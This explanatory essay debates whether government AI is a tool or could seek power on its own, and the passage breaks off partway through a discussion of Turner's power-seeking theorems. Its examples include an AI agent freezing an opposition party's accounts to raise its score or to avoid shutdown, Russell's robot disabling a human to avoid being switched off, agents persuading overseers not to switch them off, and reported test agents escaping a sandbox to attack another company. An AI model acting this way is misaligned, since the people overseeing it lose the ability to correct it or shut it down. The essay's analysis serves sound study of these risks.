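# Is government AI a tool of the people who direct it, or could it seek power of its own?

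## What does it mean to call government AI a tool?

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to look for tax fraud, sort benefit claims, search surveillance data and pick military targets. People who worry about these uses disagree about the source of the danger. Many hold that AI wants nothing for itself, so it threatens a population only when the people who command it do. Others think that a capable enough system could come to pursue power whatever its government intended. The two groups will therefore ask for different laws.

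### The terms

In this debate, a tool is something that serves only its user's purposes, as a hammer or a spreadsheet does. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions towards a goal with little step-by-step instruction. For example, an official might tell it to clear a backlog of visa applications, and it would work out which databases to open and which letters to send. Much of the dispute is about whether an AI agent can still be a tool.

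The principal is the person or body on whose behalf an agent ought to act. The word comes from law and economics, where the agent is usually human, such as a lawyer or an estate agent. In government, the principal is harder to identify. The principal of an AI system used for tax might be the official using it, the minister, the parliament that passed the tax law or the public that elected the parliament, and these may want quite different things.

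An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve another goal. Power can be either. Most politicians say they want it so they can do something with it, while a few seem to want it for its own sake. Power-seeking is behaviour that gains or keeps control over resources, options or people, whatever the motive. Some sociologists use the word much more broadly, and *From apocalyptic dystopia to banal reality* (2026) applies it to non-human actors in general, including today's chatbots.

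Misuse is harm caused by an AI system that does what a harmful principal wants. Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals an AI system acts on and the goals its principals intended. Which term applies depends on who counts as the principal, because a surveillance system can do what a minister wants while acting against the wishes of everyone else.

"Will to power" is Friedrich Nietzsche's phrase. The nineteenth-century German philosopher used it broadly for a striving in living things to grow, spend their strength and overcome resistance, which could show itself in an artist's work or an ascetic's self-discipline as much as in conquest. Scholars still dispute how literally he meant it. Writers on AI mostly use the phrase more narrowly, for a drive to dominate or to gain power for its own sake. This difference can mislead readers. *Artificial Will* uses Nietzsche's concept to argue that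 any goal-directed intelligent system can reach its ends only through certain means, including better cognition. That claim is about instrumental goals, so denying that AI has a will to power in the narrow sense is not an objection to it.

### Three claims in one

The statement that government AI is only a tool usually packs together three claims:

1. AI has no intrinsic drive for power. No system holds power as a final goal.
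2. AI does not seek power on its own account. It does not take control that no principal asked it to take, even as a means to something else.
3. The risk flows through the political actors who deploy it. When AI does political harm, the cause is what those people want or order.

Each of these claims can be true while another is false. A system that doesn't value power for its own sake might still gather it, because power helps with very many goals (the thesis of instrumental convergence). Harm might also occur without a drive for power, power-seeking or a villain. People tend to argue that AI has no drive for power, often on the ground that evolution gave humans, but not machines, a hunger for it. They then treat the claim about political actors as settled, though it needs its own argument.

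That claim also has a weak reading on which it is always true, since some person switched the system on. It is worth disputing only if it means that the people in charge really control the system, and "control" is a vague word. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reviews how the term is used in the military, management and psychology and finds that each field understands it differently. A minister who signs whatever the system recommends is only formally in control. A system that gains power has not necessarily taken it from people, either. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales separately considers what must be true of the world for AI empowerment to lead to human disempowerment.

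### One frozen bank account, four causes

Suppose that three weeks before an election, a state anti-money-laundering system freezes an opposition party's bank accounts, and the party cannot pay its printers. This could have happened in at least four ways.

In the simplest case, a minister ordered it. He named the party, and the system found every account connected with it and sent instructions to the banks. The minister misused the system, which deserves about as much blame as a telephone would have if he had used one to give the order in 1960. All three claims fit this case.

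Suppose instead that the minister never mentioned the party. He told an AI agent to cut money laundering, and the agent's score rises as suspicious transfers fall. Parties take in thousands of small donations from strangers, which can look a lot like laundering, so the agent freezes the party's account to stop the transfers. *Cultivating Intelligence* quotes a warning from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, that a machine set to play for victory will win under the rules and disregard everything else. The agent has no desire for power, so the claim about drives survives. The claim about power-seeking fails, at least if judged by behaviour, because the agent took control of other people's money unasked to improve its score. One could reply that it sought only the score, but that reply is weaker if the agent also blocks an official who tries to release the funds. As for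 political actors, the minister was careless but did not want this result, and a kinder minister using the same scoring rule would have got it too.

Training can also give an agent an aim of its own. Developers reward some outputs over others, but the system may end up pursuing something they did not intend. Suppose the agent has acquired the aim of staying in operation, and the opposition has promised to shut the programme down. Freezing the accounts would then serve the agent's aim and no principal's. This case would contradict the claim about power-seeking outright. It would also contradict the claim about political actors, except in the weak sense that a ministry put the agent into operation. It would not show an intrinsic drive, because the agent would be using power as a means of staying in operation. An agent would have a will to power only if it had come to value control for its own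 sake.

Finally, there may have been no decision. One bank's software lowers the party's rating after a burst of small deposits. A shared register passes the rating to other banks, where a years-old rule suspends any customer below a threshold, and the ministry's system treats three suspensions as grounds for a freeze. No official or AI agent was targeting the party. Both claims about the AI hold, and the harm still does not result from anyone's political purposes. Writers on gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence over institutions as AI replaces people, have this sort of process in mind.

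| Why the accounts froze | No drive for power | No power-seeking of its own | Risk flows through political actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minister ordered it | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Freezing raised the agent's score | Fits | Contradicts | Half fits: he was careless but did not want it |
| Training left the agent with its own aim | Depends on the aim | Contradicts | Contradicts |
| Automated rules added up | Fits | Fits | Contradicts |

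These cases all look the same to the party on the day, but they need different remedies. A court or an election can deal with the minister. In the other cases, somebody has to rewrite the score, withdraw the badly trained agent, or take responsibility for a chain of rules that belongs to no one. A minister who did give the order also has good reason to blame the software. The columnist Kenan Malik argues more generally, in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Exploitation* (2023), that it suits people with power to present problems as technological rather than social.

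### Who says that AI is a tool, and why

The historian Yuval Noah Harari rejects the idea that AI is a tool. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with the magazine *Noema*, he contrasts AI with the printing press and the atom bomb. People decided what to print and which cities to bomb, but he says AI starts to make such decisions itself, so it "is not a tool. It's an agent." He repeated the line on *The Daily Show*, adding that people had created something that could take power away from them.

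In *AI is not an agent* (2025), Anoush Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, criticizes that broadcast. She says public talk frames AI as a competitor that will displace people (where she places Harari), a collaborator that shares agency with them, or a tool that they direct. She accepts only the tool framing. She argues that an agent acts with forethought, intentionality, self-reactiveness and self-reflexivity, which roughly means that it steers its own conduct and can reflect on it, and that current machines can do none of this.

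Much of the disagreement between Harari and Margaryan is about what counts as an agent. For Harari, an AI is an agent if it makes decisions, while Margaryan also requires the inner life of a person who makes them. The money-laundering agent passes his test and fails hers, but the party's accounts are frozen either way. So even if Margaryan is right about agency, the claim that AI does not seek power on its own account could still be false. Part of her case is also a recommendation that AI "should remain firmly under human control", which would be unnecessary for an ordinary tool like a hammer. Her better point, which she takes from the philosopher Thomas Fuchs, is that when people describe agency as passing from humans to machines, it has more accurately passed to those who design and control the machines. Describing AI as a rival can hide the role of these people.

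In *Beyond control* (2025), the philosophers Inês Hipólito and Paul Podosky distinguish four positions on AI by asking whether people can control it and whether it is free of values.

| | People can control AI | People cannot control AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI is value-free | Value-Free Instrumentalism | Determinism |
| AI carries values | Value-Laden Critical Theory | Substantialism |

Instrumentalism is the everyday view that technology is a neutral tool. Determinists think that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts. Substantialism is the most pessimistic of the four views. *From Essentialism to Constructivism* describes the older theories behind it, which hold that the tools people use shape their whole way of life, that means cannot be separated from ends, and that technique, in the words of the French theorist Jacques Ellul, "has become autonomous". Hipólito and Podosky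 take the critical-theory position that AI carries the values of the society and the interests that produced it, but people can still control it. They argue that if AI seems out of control, the cause is power relations between people, and that the serious dangers come from controllers whose motives may not match the public interest.

This position defends the claim about political actors but gives up the idea that the tool is neutral. Hipólito's earlier commentary, *The Human Roots of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), opens with the theorist Karen Barad's remark that technologies are "not mere tools". The position accounts well for the minister's order and for the careless score, since somebody's priorities went into it, but less well for the agent with a stray aim. Why AI seems out of control is a separate question from whether a particular system will obey, which requires tests on that system.

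Malik reaches a similar conclusion more directly. He wrote in 2023 that tools rarely cause harm by themselves; people exploit them, especially people with power, and a few already hold power to the detriment of the majority. He also argued that fear of AI rests on an exaggerated idea of its abilities, because ChatGPT predicts the next word and has negligible understanding of the world. That second argument is much less convincing now. Sceptics call AI a stochastic parrot, meaning a system that strings together plausible words. The economist Daron Acemoglu, hardly an enthusiast, said in an August 2026 interview that one would need one's "head in the sand" to believe this, as Nick Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*. Anyone who calls AI a tool today needs to explain why a capable system would remain one.

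Acemoglu (2024) makes an argument that survives this. In *The AI Safety Debate is All Wrong*, an essay for Project Syndicate, he complains that people anthropomorphise AI when they should ask who controls it. The full text, which the Oman Observer (2024) reprinted, includes a thought experiment about T, the date on which artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. By AGI he means a superintelligence that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, and he thought it highly unlikely that the world was on the way there. He stipulates that AI does not act for itself before T; if it starts to do so sooner, that day becomes T. One year before T, the systems are almost superintelligent and a human body controls them. He calls it Corporation X, though it might be a government. If X wishes to destroy democracy and enslave people, it already can. It may also wreck democracy without wishing to,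 for instance by enriching its shareholders until inequality becomes too great for democracy to work. Safeguards inside the models will not stop X, because it can use its technology however it likes. Nor does Acemoglu expect a rival Corporation Y to help, since competition could make both more ruthless.

The argument shows that people can misuse AI before machines become autonomous, but it shows much less about what happens afterwards, because the thought experiment stops a year before that difficulty begins. By stipulation, T moves to whatever day a system starts acting for itself, so the argument cannot show how far off T is or whether it has passed. *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, a blog post about a different Acemoglu article, mocks the general pattern by comparing it to arguing that nobody need worry about famine in 2100 because climate change is already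 feeding hurricanes. This criticism only partly applies to the 2024 essay, where Acemoglu concedes that others would think alignment vital once AGI existed and mainly claims that misuse is the most immediate danger. That claim about priority is sensible, but it does not show that the safety debate is "all wrong".

His view of technology has shifted a little. In 2024 he started from the premise that any technology can serve good or bad ends. In *World must carefully consider AI's purpose*, a 2026 Arab News column on Pope Leo's first encyclical, he praises the Pope for pointing out that technology "is never neutral". This moves him one step in Hipólito and Podosky's table, from instrumentalism to critical theory, but his conclusion about who controls technology has not changed.

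People can fear what rulers will do with AI without taking a view on whether AI itself is a threat. In *Into the darkness?*, the political philosopher Chris Bertram (2026) says he does not know how real the threat to human survival is, but he is gripped by the prospect of a tyranny that never ends. People who resist a government have to find one another, argue and plan, and a state whose AI reads all of this as it happens can send the police before they act. It would even be hard for a family to hide someone in the basement, because the building's digital readings would change and stand out from the neighbours'. Bertram is assuming that the AI works well and does what the state tells it. If either assumption is wrong, the danger would be different but would hardly go away. For example, a faulty system could send the police to break into the wrong house.

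### Opposite policies from the same premise

If the danger comes from whoever commands the AI, the obvious response is to restrain that person or body. People who accept this still disagree sharply about whom to restrain.

Finn Andreen argues in *The Threats of AI Come from the State*, published by the libertarian outlet Mises Wire, that the threat comes from the state. He complains that AI scientists warn of "bad actors" and then ask for government involvement, even though, in his view, the state has the worst record of any bad actor. He points to the analytics software that Palantir provides to US agencies, and to Anthropic's work with Palantir and Amazon for American intelligence and defence. He thinks AI could also strengthen citizens by putting legislation into plain language or checking public spending, provided that it stays largely open, decentralised and encrypted.

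Acemoglu wants to restrain both companies and governments. In the 2024 essay, he calls for much stronger institutions to rein in technology firms and for democratic action to keep governments that control AI accountable. In the Arab News column, he adds antitrust action and regulation of surveillance and autonomous weapons. Much of this requires a state strong enough to take on the world's largest firms, and Andreen would not want to build such a state.

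Donald Trump has used a version of the premise to reject new restraints. On 14 September 2026 he wrote that the only control or guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the United States has one, as Herb Scribner (2026) reported for Axios in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*. He was answering Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who had called for greater government oversight, according to the Associated Press in *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He also said that the government already has "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies and that more restrictions could make the country lose its lead over China, as Scripps News reported in *Trump downplays need for AI guardrails as industry leaders call for regulation*. He had sounded less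 sure in July, when he was asked about an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and carried out thousands of cyberattacks. He replied, "We're looking at controls", according to Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls*.

The September remark is compatible with AI going wrong by itself, but it leaves the president as the only safeguard. An attentive president might well catch the money-laundering agent or order somebody to untangle the chain of rules. But relying on the president gives no protection when he is the one who orders the accounts frozen, and the next president inherits the same systems whether or not he is strong and smart.

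## Is the drive for power a product of evolution that machines lack?

People who claim that AI has no intrinsic drive for power usually argue that humans want power because evolution made them want it, and AI did not evolve. The psychologist Steven Pinker published a version of this argument in 2019, as did the neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI.

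### The argument

It has four steps:

1. Humans and some other social animals seek dominance because doing so helped their ancestors to survive and reproduce.
2. Intelligence is a separate thing, so an animal or a machine can be clever without wanting to dominate anyone.
3. AI systems did not come out of that kind of struggle.
4. So an AI has no drive for power unless somebody builds one in.

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal and says the goal has to come from somewhere else. In humans, both are products of natural selection, which he calls inherently competitive, so human reasoning came with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources. He thinks people who expect the same of machines have mistaken a circuit in one primate's brain for the nature of intelligence. He says their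 fear owes more to "a Nietzschean will to power" than to Norbert Wiener's analysis of purpose as information and control.

Pinker ends with Wiener's remark that the danger to society comes not from the machine itself "but from what man makes of it", which is close to the claim that the risk comes through political actors. But Pinker also quotes Wiener's warning that a machine which learns will "in no way be obliged to make such decisions as we should have made", so Wiener evidently worried about both the machine and its use. Pinker himself does not worry about surveillance technology, because he thinks that freedom of thought depends on norms and institutions and hardly at all on gadgets. He worries more about vague laws and the discretion of prosecutors, so he does not simply move the danger from the AI to the government using it.

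In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American, Zador and LeCun say that intelligence does not produce a drive for domination any more than horns do. They accept that people will probably turn AI into weapons, and even imagine superintelligent robots fighting a third world war. But they say humans would still command the robots and would have only themselves to blame.

LeCun still holds the conclusion. Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026) reported on 1 October that LeCun was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. On 12 October he told an audience in Seoul that AI taking over the world is science fiction, according to 박's *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (2026). He argued there that current AI is not clever enough to control humanity and that progress will be gradual. Those arguments are about ability, so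 they get weaker as the systems improve. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation about AI in science, he says he has no doubt that machines will one day match humans in every domain, and yet "we will still be their boss". To be confident of that, he needs an argument that would still hold for a very clever machine, and the evolutionary argument is meant to provide it.

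### Elephants and orangutans

The evidence for the second step comes largely from animals. Zador and LeCun point out that female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males frequently fight for dominance because only the strongest mate. Orangutans are among the cleverest animals and live mostly alone. The females do not seek dominance, and the males only occasionally fight over females. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance-seeking is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. The Decoder reported that LeCun makes the same point about offices, where the cleverest person does not automatically become the boss.

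Elephants are a good example because males and females presumably have similar intelligence but treat rivals differently. This is reasonable evidence that a desire for power does not automatically come with intelligence.

However, this argument doesn't show that a clever machine will be harmless. If goals are separate from intelligence, we can't tell from a system's intelligence whether its goals are good or bad. Zador and LeCun say that intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it", so their argument depends on people managing to give a machine the goals they had in mind. The example of elephants doesn't show that people can do this.

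### Human ambition in the training text

The third step is literally true, since no AI system descends from competing primates. But developers train large language models to predict the next word in large amounts of human writing, and evolution shaped the people who wrote it. Their writing includes campaign memoirs, office emails and letters from people plotting to depose somebody. A model can better predict how such a letter continues if it represents what the writer wants and how people like that try to get it. So a model might pick up the habits of power-seekers without any evolution of its own.

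Defenders reply that a machine can imitate talk of ambition without having any, just as an actor can play Macbeth without wanting the Scottish throne. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, writes in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* that AIs do not "want" anything, and that even a superintelligent one would sit waiting for input. LeCun made a similar point in a February 2026 reply to his fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, saying that language models have no objectives and "merely emulate the humans" who wrote their training text. *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces the reply.

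Machines may well lack an inner drive for power, and a model's speeches about ruling the world are very poor evidence that it wants to. But LeCun also said that language models are unsafe for this reason. Unlike an actor with a blunt dagger, an AI agent can do real harm while playing a role. If a ministry gives an agent access to bank accounts and it imitates a ruthless official, the accounts get frozen whether or not the agent wants anything.

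One weakness of the training-data argument is that models also learn from text about obedient civil servants, from resignation letters and from thousands of years of complaints about tyrants. The argument shows that a model could produce power-seeking behaviour, but not that it will tend to. Much depends on later training, in which people rate a model's answers and the developers adjust it towards the better ones. LeCun said in Seoul that such fine-tuning can stop language models from giving dangerous answers. In the conversation with Manyika, however, he complains that fine-tuning always misses a long tail of questions, on which a system that had seemed clever can suddenly look stupid. He was talking about wrong answers, but a model could presumably also behave badly in situations that fine-tuning missed, and finding out whether it does requires tests on actual models.

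### Competition between AI systems

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety disputes the third step on different grounds. He argues that natural selection requires only a population whose members vary, a way for later members to keep the traits of earlier ones, and traits that affect which members spread, so it can happen outside biology. AI agents could meet these conditions, because firms adapt them to different jobs, copy the designs that do well and drop the rest.

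Hendrycks imagines one company that tells its agent "don't break the law" and a less responsible one that tells its agent "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent has more ways to make a profit, so it tends to do better and other companies copy it. An agent that gathers influence, or persuades its overseers not to switch it off, has a similar advantage. After months in which nothing needs correcting, companies gradually stop checking their agents and give them vaguer tasks, then access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Nobody has to design an agent to seek power for this to happen. Hendrycks calls the story speculative, but he expects militaries and governments to face the same pressure as companies, since a country that holds back could lose to one that doesn't.

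Pinker's own premise can support an argument against him. If human reasoning came with a desire to dominate because natural selection is competitive, then competition between AI systems might give them the same desire.

The comparison with evolution is less close than it looks. Wolves became dogs because people kept the docile ones, and people who buy AI systems will mostly want systems that do as they are told. A finance ministry, for example, would not renew the contract for an agent that had tried to take over the treasury. This selection favours obedience as long as buyers can see disobedience and do not profit from it. Hendrycks is therefore most convincing about agents that hide what they are doing or whose lawbreaking benefits their owners. In the second case the owners deserve most of the blame, which fits the claim about political actors fairly well.

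He also uses the word "selfish" broadly. According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, an AI that automates a task and leaves many people jobless has behaved selfishly even if it does not know what a human is. A combine harvester that replaces farm workers would also meet that definition. Competition probably does favour AI that is selfish in this sense, but that is very different from favouring AI with a drive to rule.

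Pinker also suggests a more hopeful kind of selection. Deaths from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% from their early twentieth-century highs, because governments and engineers studied the accidents and changed the designs. That is a good precedent for AI failures that people notice and survive, but it is less reassuring about an agent that has learned to look safe during inspections.

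### Building a drive in

The fourth step makes an exception for built-in drives, and LeCun wants to build some into AI. In *Yann Thoughts*, a Futurism article about his Twitter posts, he says that evolution hardwired humans for dominance or submission and that AI assistants will simply have "hardwired drives to submit and not dominate".

LeCun returned to the idea in August 2025, after Geoffrey Hinton, a fellow "godfather of AI", argued that it was only a matter of time before AI became power-hungry enough to threaten people. Hinton wanted companies to give their models "maternal instincts" (Fortune, 2025). LeCun called this a simplified version of what he had advocated for years, which was to build systems that can act only to complete the goals people give them, within guardrails such as empathy and subservience to humans. He described these guardrails as the AI equivalent of animals' instincts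 and drives. He said there would also be many simpler rules, such as not swinging your arm around near people, "especially if you're holding a kitchen knife" (The Decoder).

*Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) argues that machines are safe because they have no instincts left over from evolution. The newer argument is that they are safe because engineers have given them the right instincts, so their safety depends on how well the engineers do this.

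Engineers may also have reasons to install drives that are less meek. LeCun's own design for an autonomous machine has a module of built-in drives called the "intrinsic cost". A critique of it, *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, quotes his examples. The machine might feel "good" when it perceives joy in nearby humans, but also when it has a full supply of energy or influences the state of the world. LeCun suggests the last drive to motivate agency. It is fairly close to what Nietzsche meant by the will to power in the broad sense, though it is hardly a lust for conquest.

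### The robot that fetches coffee

The most damaging objection accepts all four steps. When LeCun shared the article on Facebook in 2019, the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied with a toy problem, recorded in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off on the way, but the robot has a button that switches off the human. If the chance of being switched off is *p* and nothing else can go wrong, the robot succeeds with probability 1 if it presses the button and 1 − *p* if it doesn't. Pressing the button is therefore the best policy for any *p* above zero. Russell stressed that the robot has no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct, only the desire to fetch the coffee.

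Zador objected that attacking people is risky, since they would retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves. In the toy problem, this means pressing the button has its own chance of failure, *q*, so the robot should press it only if *q* is smaller than *p*. Russell answered that Zador had changed the problem. Russell was right, although real life does contain something like *q*. But a robot restrained only by this risk behaves well only as long as it expects to lose.

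LeCun did not dispute the mathematics. His replies were about engineering:

- Once the coffee has arrived, the robot has no further reason to protect itself.
- One would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, and incompetent to leave no way of adding more later. It would be like building a car without brakes.
- Even a superintelligent machine would be physically vulnerable, and a second machine built only to stop it would win if it had similar computing power.

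The first reply works for coffee but not for cutting money laundering, a job that is never finished. The second would be hard for governments to follow, because they have a long history of setting careless targets. LeCun mentioned that Facebook, where he then worked, had stopped maximising clicks some years before. Russell took this as proof that a capable company had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. LeCun saw it as an ordinary case of people noticing a side effect and fixing it. Both descriptions are accurate, and the fix was possible because Facebook's software did not resist it.

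LeCun also argued that goals adopted as a means to something else are much weaker than hardwired ones. Otherwise, he said, clever but solitary animals like orangutans would try to dominate one another. But they may not try only because an orangutan that feeds alone in a forest would gain little by commanding others. An AI agent that runs a ministry's payments might gain a good deal by controlling who can switch it off.

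Pinker also has an answer to accidents of this kind. He calls it self-refuting to imagine an AI brilliant enough to rewire human brains but too stupid to understand what people meant by a request, because grasping a speaker's intentions is part of intelligence. This argument rules out an AI that takes every request literally because it misunderstands, but not one that understands the minister perfectly and pursues its score anyway. Pinker himself says that being smart is not the same as wanting something, so an AI could understand what the minister wants without wanting it too.

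In 2019 LeCun also compared the dispute to arguing about the sex of angels, because essentially no AI system was autonomous. He can't say that now, because in July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed badly designed test environments. Kaplan, writing in Persuasion the day after the story broke, pointed out that OpenAI had disabled safeguards and told the system to attempt advanced attacks, and that after getting out, the system finished the task and reported its results. If they are right, the incident isn't evidence of a drive for power. But Russell's robot also only does its job, and nobody had asked the agents to break into Hugging Face.

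The evolutionary argument rightly places the burden of proof on anyone who claims that an AI system values power for its own sake. They should explain how that drive arose, whether through the training text, competition or design, and the system's intelligence alone is not an explanation. But the argument concerns only final goals. The researcher Alex Turner, who reviewed the 2019 exchange on his website TurnTrout, complained that both sides should have been debating how likely it is that seeking power is the best policy, or that a system learns to seek it. Facts about primates can't settle that question, because a system can seek power as a means to another goal without having inherited a desire for it.

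## Could an AI seek power as a means to some other goal?

In Stuart Russell's example, a robot disables a human to avoid being switched off, because it cannot fetch coffee once it is off. A robot that processed visa applications or looked for tax fraud would have the same reason to avoid being switched off. The thesis of instrumental convergence extends this reasoning to very many final goals, and from survival to other means of achieving them, such as resources and power.

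### The chess robot

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) sets out an early version of the argument. Stephen Omohundro presented it that March at a conference in Memphis, where a speaker on military robots had just suggested that some of the audience might rather hear about chess machines. Omohundro replied that even a chess robot could be harmful (*AGI-08 Talk*, 2009).

Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever the goal is. He says that without careful design, a robot whose goal is to win chess games would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". It can't win games while it is off, so it has a reason to stop people from turning it off. Extra computers would improve its play, so it has a reason to break into other machines. It would win fewer games if somebody gave it a different goal, so it has a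 reason to prevent that.

He called these tendencies drives and said they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted". He thought engineers should counteract them, and he did not expect much resistance. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he complains that adults at his lectures had stood up, red in the face, to scream at him, though his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the argument.

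Real chess programs don't resist being closed, because they search only through legal moves, and guarding the plug is not a legal move. The argument that an AI would resist shutdown to achieve its goal applies only to a system that can represent its own off switch and do something about it. An AI agent in a ministry might well be such a system, since it could come across emails about cancelling its contract.

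Omohundro's argument also requires the machine to pursue its goal consistently. For this he relies on a theorem from economics. Roughly, others can exploit an agent unless it acts as if it were maximising expected utility (the value of each outcome, weighted by its probability). For example, somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste petrol. Omohundro expected a self-improving machine to find such flaws in itself and remove them.

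Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, accepts that a true maximiser would, for many goals, have reason to control nearly everything, but she doubts that useful machines will go that far. True maximisation takes an impossible amount of computation, so every real system falls somewhere between a thermostat and a maximiser. A thermostat at the maximiser end would keep your room at 68 degrees by influencing your culture and "building a vast mining empire". Grace thinks many useful systems could stop well short of this. They might plan and forecast like somebody trying to make Walmart profitable, without looking for strange new routes to profit. She adds that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who help the company in unforeseen ways.

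She is probably right about employers, and civil services rely on rules more than most employers do. But people buy AI agents so that they don't have to spell out every step. The more freedom they give an agent to choose how to reach a goal, the more Omohundro's argument applies.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) named the thesis and gave it its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argues that certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. For example, filing a tax return helps people with many of their goals, mainly by keeping them out of trouble, but we wouldn't normally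 say they have a drive to do it.

Bostrom argues that an agent with a modest goal might still seek more resources. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them, then keep using resources to recheck the count for as long as it had no better use for them. He also makes a less often quoted exception for an agent that competes with others of similar power, which may not find it worthwhile to grab resources. He says that nobody yet fully understands how such rivalry would change the argument.

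### From power-seeking to catastrophe

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith built these ideas into an argument about what might happen by 2070. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, rejects the argument but summarises its six premises:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are powerful and act as agents.
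2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build aligned systems of this kind than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
6. This loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Here, "powerful" systems are those that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military or political strategy, and persuasion (*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, 2023). Carlsmith suggests that "high-impact" means more than a trillion dollars of damage.

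Each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true, so the probability of the conclusion is the product of the six premises' probabilities. If each premise were 60% likely, the conclusion would be just under 5% likely. Carlsmith's original estimate happened to be 5%. Rohin Shah, in the Alignment Newsletter, got 3% with his own numbers and then thought 4% was more accurate. Both estimates are several years old, and AI has changed a lot since.

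The second and third premises are largely about people, since somebody has to build the misaligned system and somebody has to find it attractive. Someone who thinks the risk comes through political actors could accept Carlsmith's argument and still blame the minister who signed the contract. But the fourth premise contradicts the claim that AI does not seek power of its own. That claim can also fail on a much smaller scale, without harm to humanity as a whole, as it does when the agent freezes a party's accounts.

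### Turner's theorem

Thorstad says that the third and fourth premises both depend on instrumental convergence. In 2021, Alex Turner and four colleagues tried to give part of this idea a mathematical basis in their paper *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*.

The model has a finite number of states, like the positions in a one-player board game. In each state, the agent can take actions that lead to other states. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and the agent collects that number whenever it is there. Later rewards count for less than earlier ones. An optimal policy is a plan that collects the largest possible total.

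If we don't know an agent's reward function, we can't say what its optimal policy is. But we can ask how good a position it would be in on average, across all the reward functions it might have. This is how Turner and colleagues define power. The power of a state is the average of the best total that the agent could obtain from there:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the highest total reward the agent can get from state s, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for more patient agents. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because power concerns the future. The fraction at the front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

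A toy example shows how the argument works. Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or go to a junction, where it chooses one of three other outcomes and stays there. We don't know how much it values any of the four outcomes, so we draw each value independently from the same continuous distribution, such as one where all numbers between 0 and 1 are equally likely. For simplicity, we ignore any reward at the junction itself and any discount for arriving a step later.

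Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the best, so shutdown is the best only one time in four. An agent that chooses its best outcome will therefore avoid shutdown 75% of the time, although we gave it no wish to survive. If the second action led to 99 outcomes instead of three, the agent would avoid shutdown 99% of the time.

The power formula gives a similar result. With values drawn between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

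Turner and colleagues do not need to assume independent draws. Any four different values can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the highest value is behind the second action. Their theorems generalise this count. If the futures available from one state include a relabelled copy of the futures available from another, then the first state has more power than the second under at least as many shufflings of the values as the reverse. The same holds for which action is optimal, provided the agent can't reach either set of futures by another route. Permanent shutdown has only one future, so it does badly in nearly any comparison.

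These theorems assume that the agent's environment has a finite number of states and that the agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards. They describe optimal policies, but a real system has whatever policy its training produced. They therefore can't show whether a system learns to seek power, which Turner treats as a separate question. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to extend the approach to trained agents in 2023.

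The paper's most alarming claim is also unproven. Turner and colleagues "conjecture" that very patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", extrapolating from what they proved about keeping options open.

### The bank robbery

Thorstad thinks that discussions of instrumental convergence run together three claims:

- **Goal Realization:** some things would increase the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals.
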